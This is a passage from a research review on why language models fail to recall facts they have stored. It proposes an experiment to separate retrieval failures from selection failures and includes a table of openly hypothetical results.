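No study has shown a double dissociation, in which each of two remedies repairs a class of error that the other does not. A full double dissociation may be impossible for missing facts, because looking up the answer repairs both missing facts and failures to retrieve stored ones. Improving how a model uses stored facts, however, should help only when the model has stored the fact it needs.

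The results for thinking fit this prediction. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, thinking recovered a much larger share of the facts that had passed the storage test than of those that had failed it. In *HACK*, steering the internal state also corrected more errors about known facts than about unknown ones. But Simhi and colleagues calculated a separate steering vector from each group's errors and reported its effect only on that group. To show that the two kinds of error need different changes, they would also have to test each vector on the other group.

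Retrieval and selection failures could in principle show a full double dissociation. Testing this would require an open model whose thinking can be switched off, such as Qwen3. Researchers would first sort the model's errors using the tests of stored facts, middle-layer states and full-answer probabilities. They would keep only the clear cases and, as far as possible, match the two groups on how far the right answer trailed the wrong one at the output.

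The researchers would then try two remedies on both groups. To help retrieval, they could give the model related facts it had recalled earlier, leaving out any that revealed the answer. To help selection, they could train only the last few layers on other questions, rewarding right answers over their strongest competitors. This training could not change what earlier layers had retrieved by the time the model began its answer. Filler text and training on random rewards would serve as controls, and the researchers would also count how many right answers each remedy turned wrong.

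The table gives invented results, after subtracting the controls, for two possible outcomes.

| Remedy and type of error | If the stages are separate | If the errors differ only in difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Related facts, retrieval failures | 35% corrected | 15% corrected |
| Related facts, selection failures | 10% corrected | 35% corrected |
| Last-layer training, retrieval failures | 5% corrected | 10% corrected |
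| Last-layer training, selection failures | 30% corrected | 30% corrected |

In the middle column, each remedy works best on a different class. In the last column, both work best on selection failures, which would suggest that those errors were closer to being right. Yang and colleagues' results look more like the last column, because training corrected more errors when the right answer had appeared more often beforehand. But they tested only one remedy that worked, and it could change every layer.

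The same design could include expression failures by asking the questions in several languages and adding Lu and colleagues' translation vector. The vector should fix errors where the model had retrieved the right answer in English, but not errors where it had never retrieved that answer.

### Could one remedy make sorting unnecessary?

The stage of an error may not matter to a developer if one remedy corrects errors from every stage. Thinking comes close to doing this for some models, but even the strongest models failed to recall some facts they had stored with it turned on. Thinking also takes time and computation, and using it only where it is needed would require a model to detect when its direct answer is likely to be wrong.

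Looking up the answer can in principle correct an error from any stage, if a reliable source contains the answer and the model uses it properly. But search agents still give false answers when their searches fail, so *To Answer or to Abstain* trained them to decline. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that some questions have no available answer, however well a model searches or reasons. Lookup is also slower than recall, and a model writing a long text would have to decide which statements to check.

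Sorting errors by stage requires the right answers in advance, so it is a tool for developers and cannot guide a model while it answers a new question. Profiling one of the strongest models on the 2,150 facts in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* also costs about $500. The results may not carry over to another model. When Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of models on questions that both could answer, the models' errors overlapped by only 9% to 16%.

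For someone preparing fine-tuning data, even a rough sort may be worth the effort. Kaplan and colleagues separated known facts from unknown ones using only repeated questions under different prompts. Training on the known facts alone taught the model the answer format without the 15-point loss.
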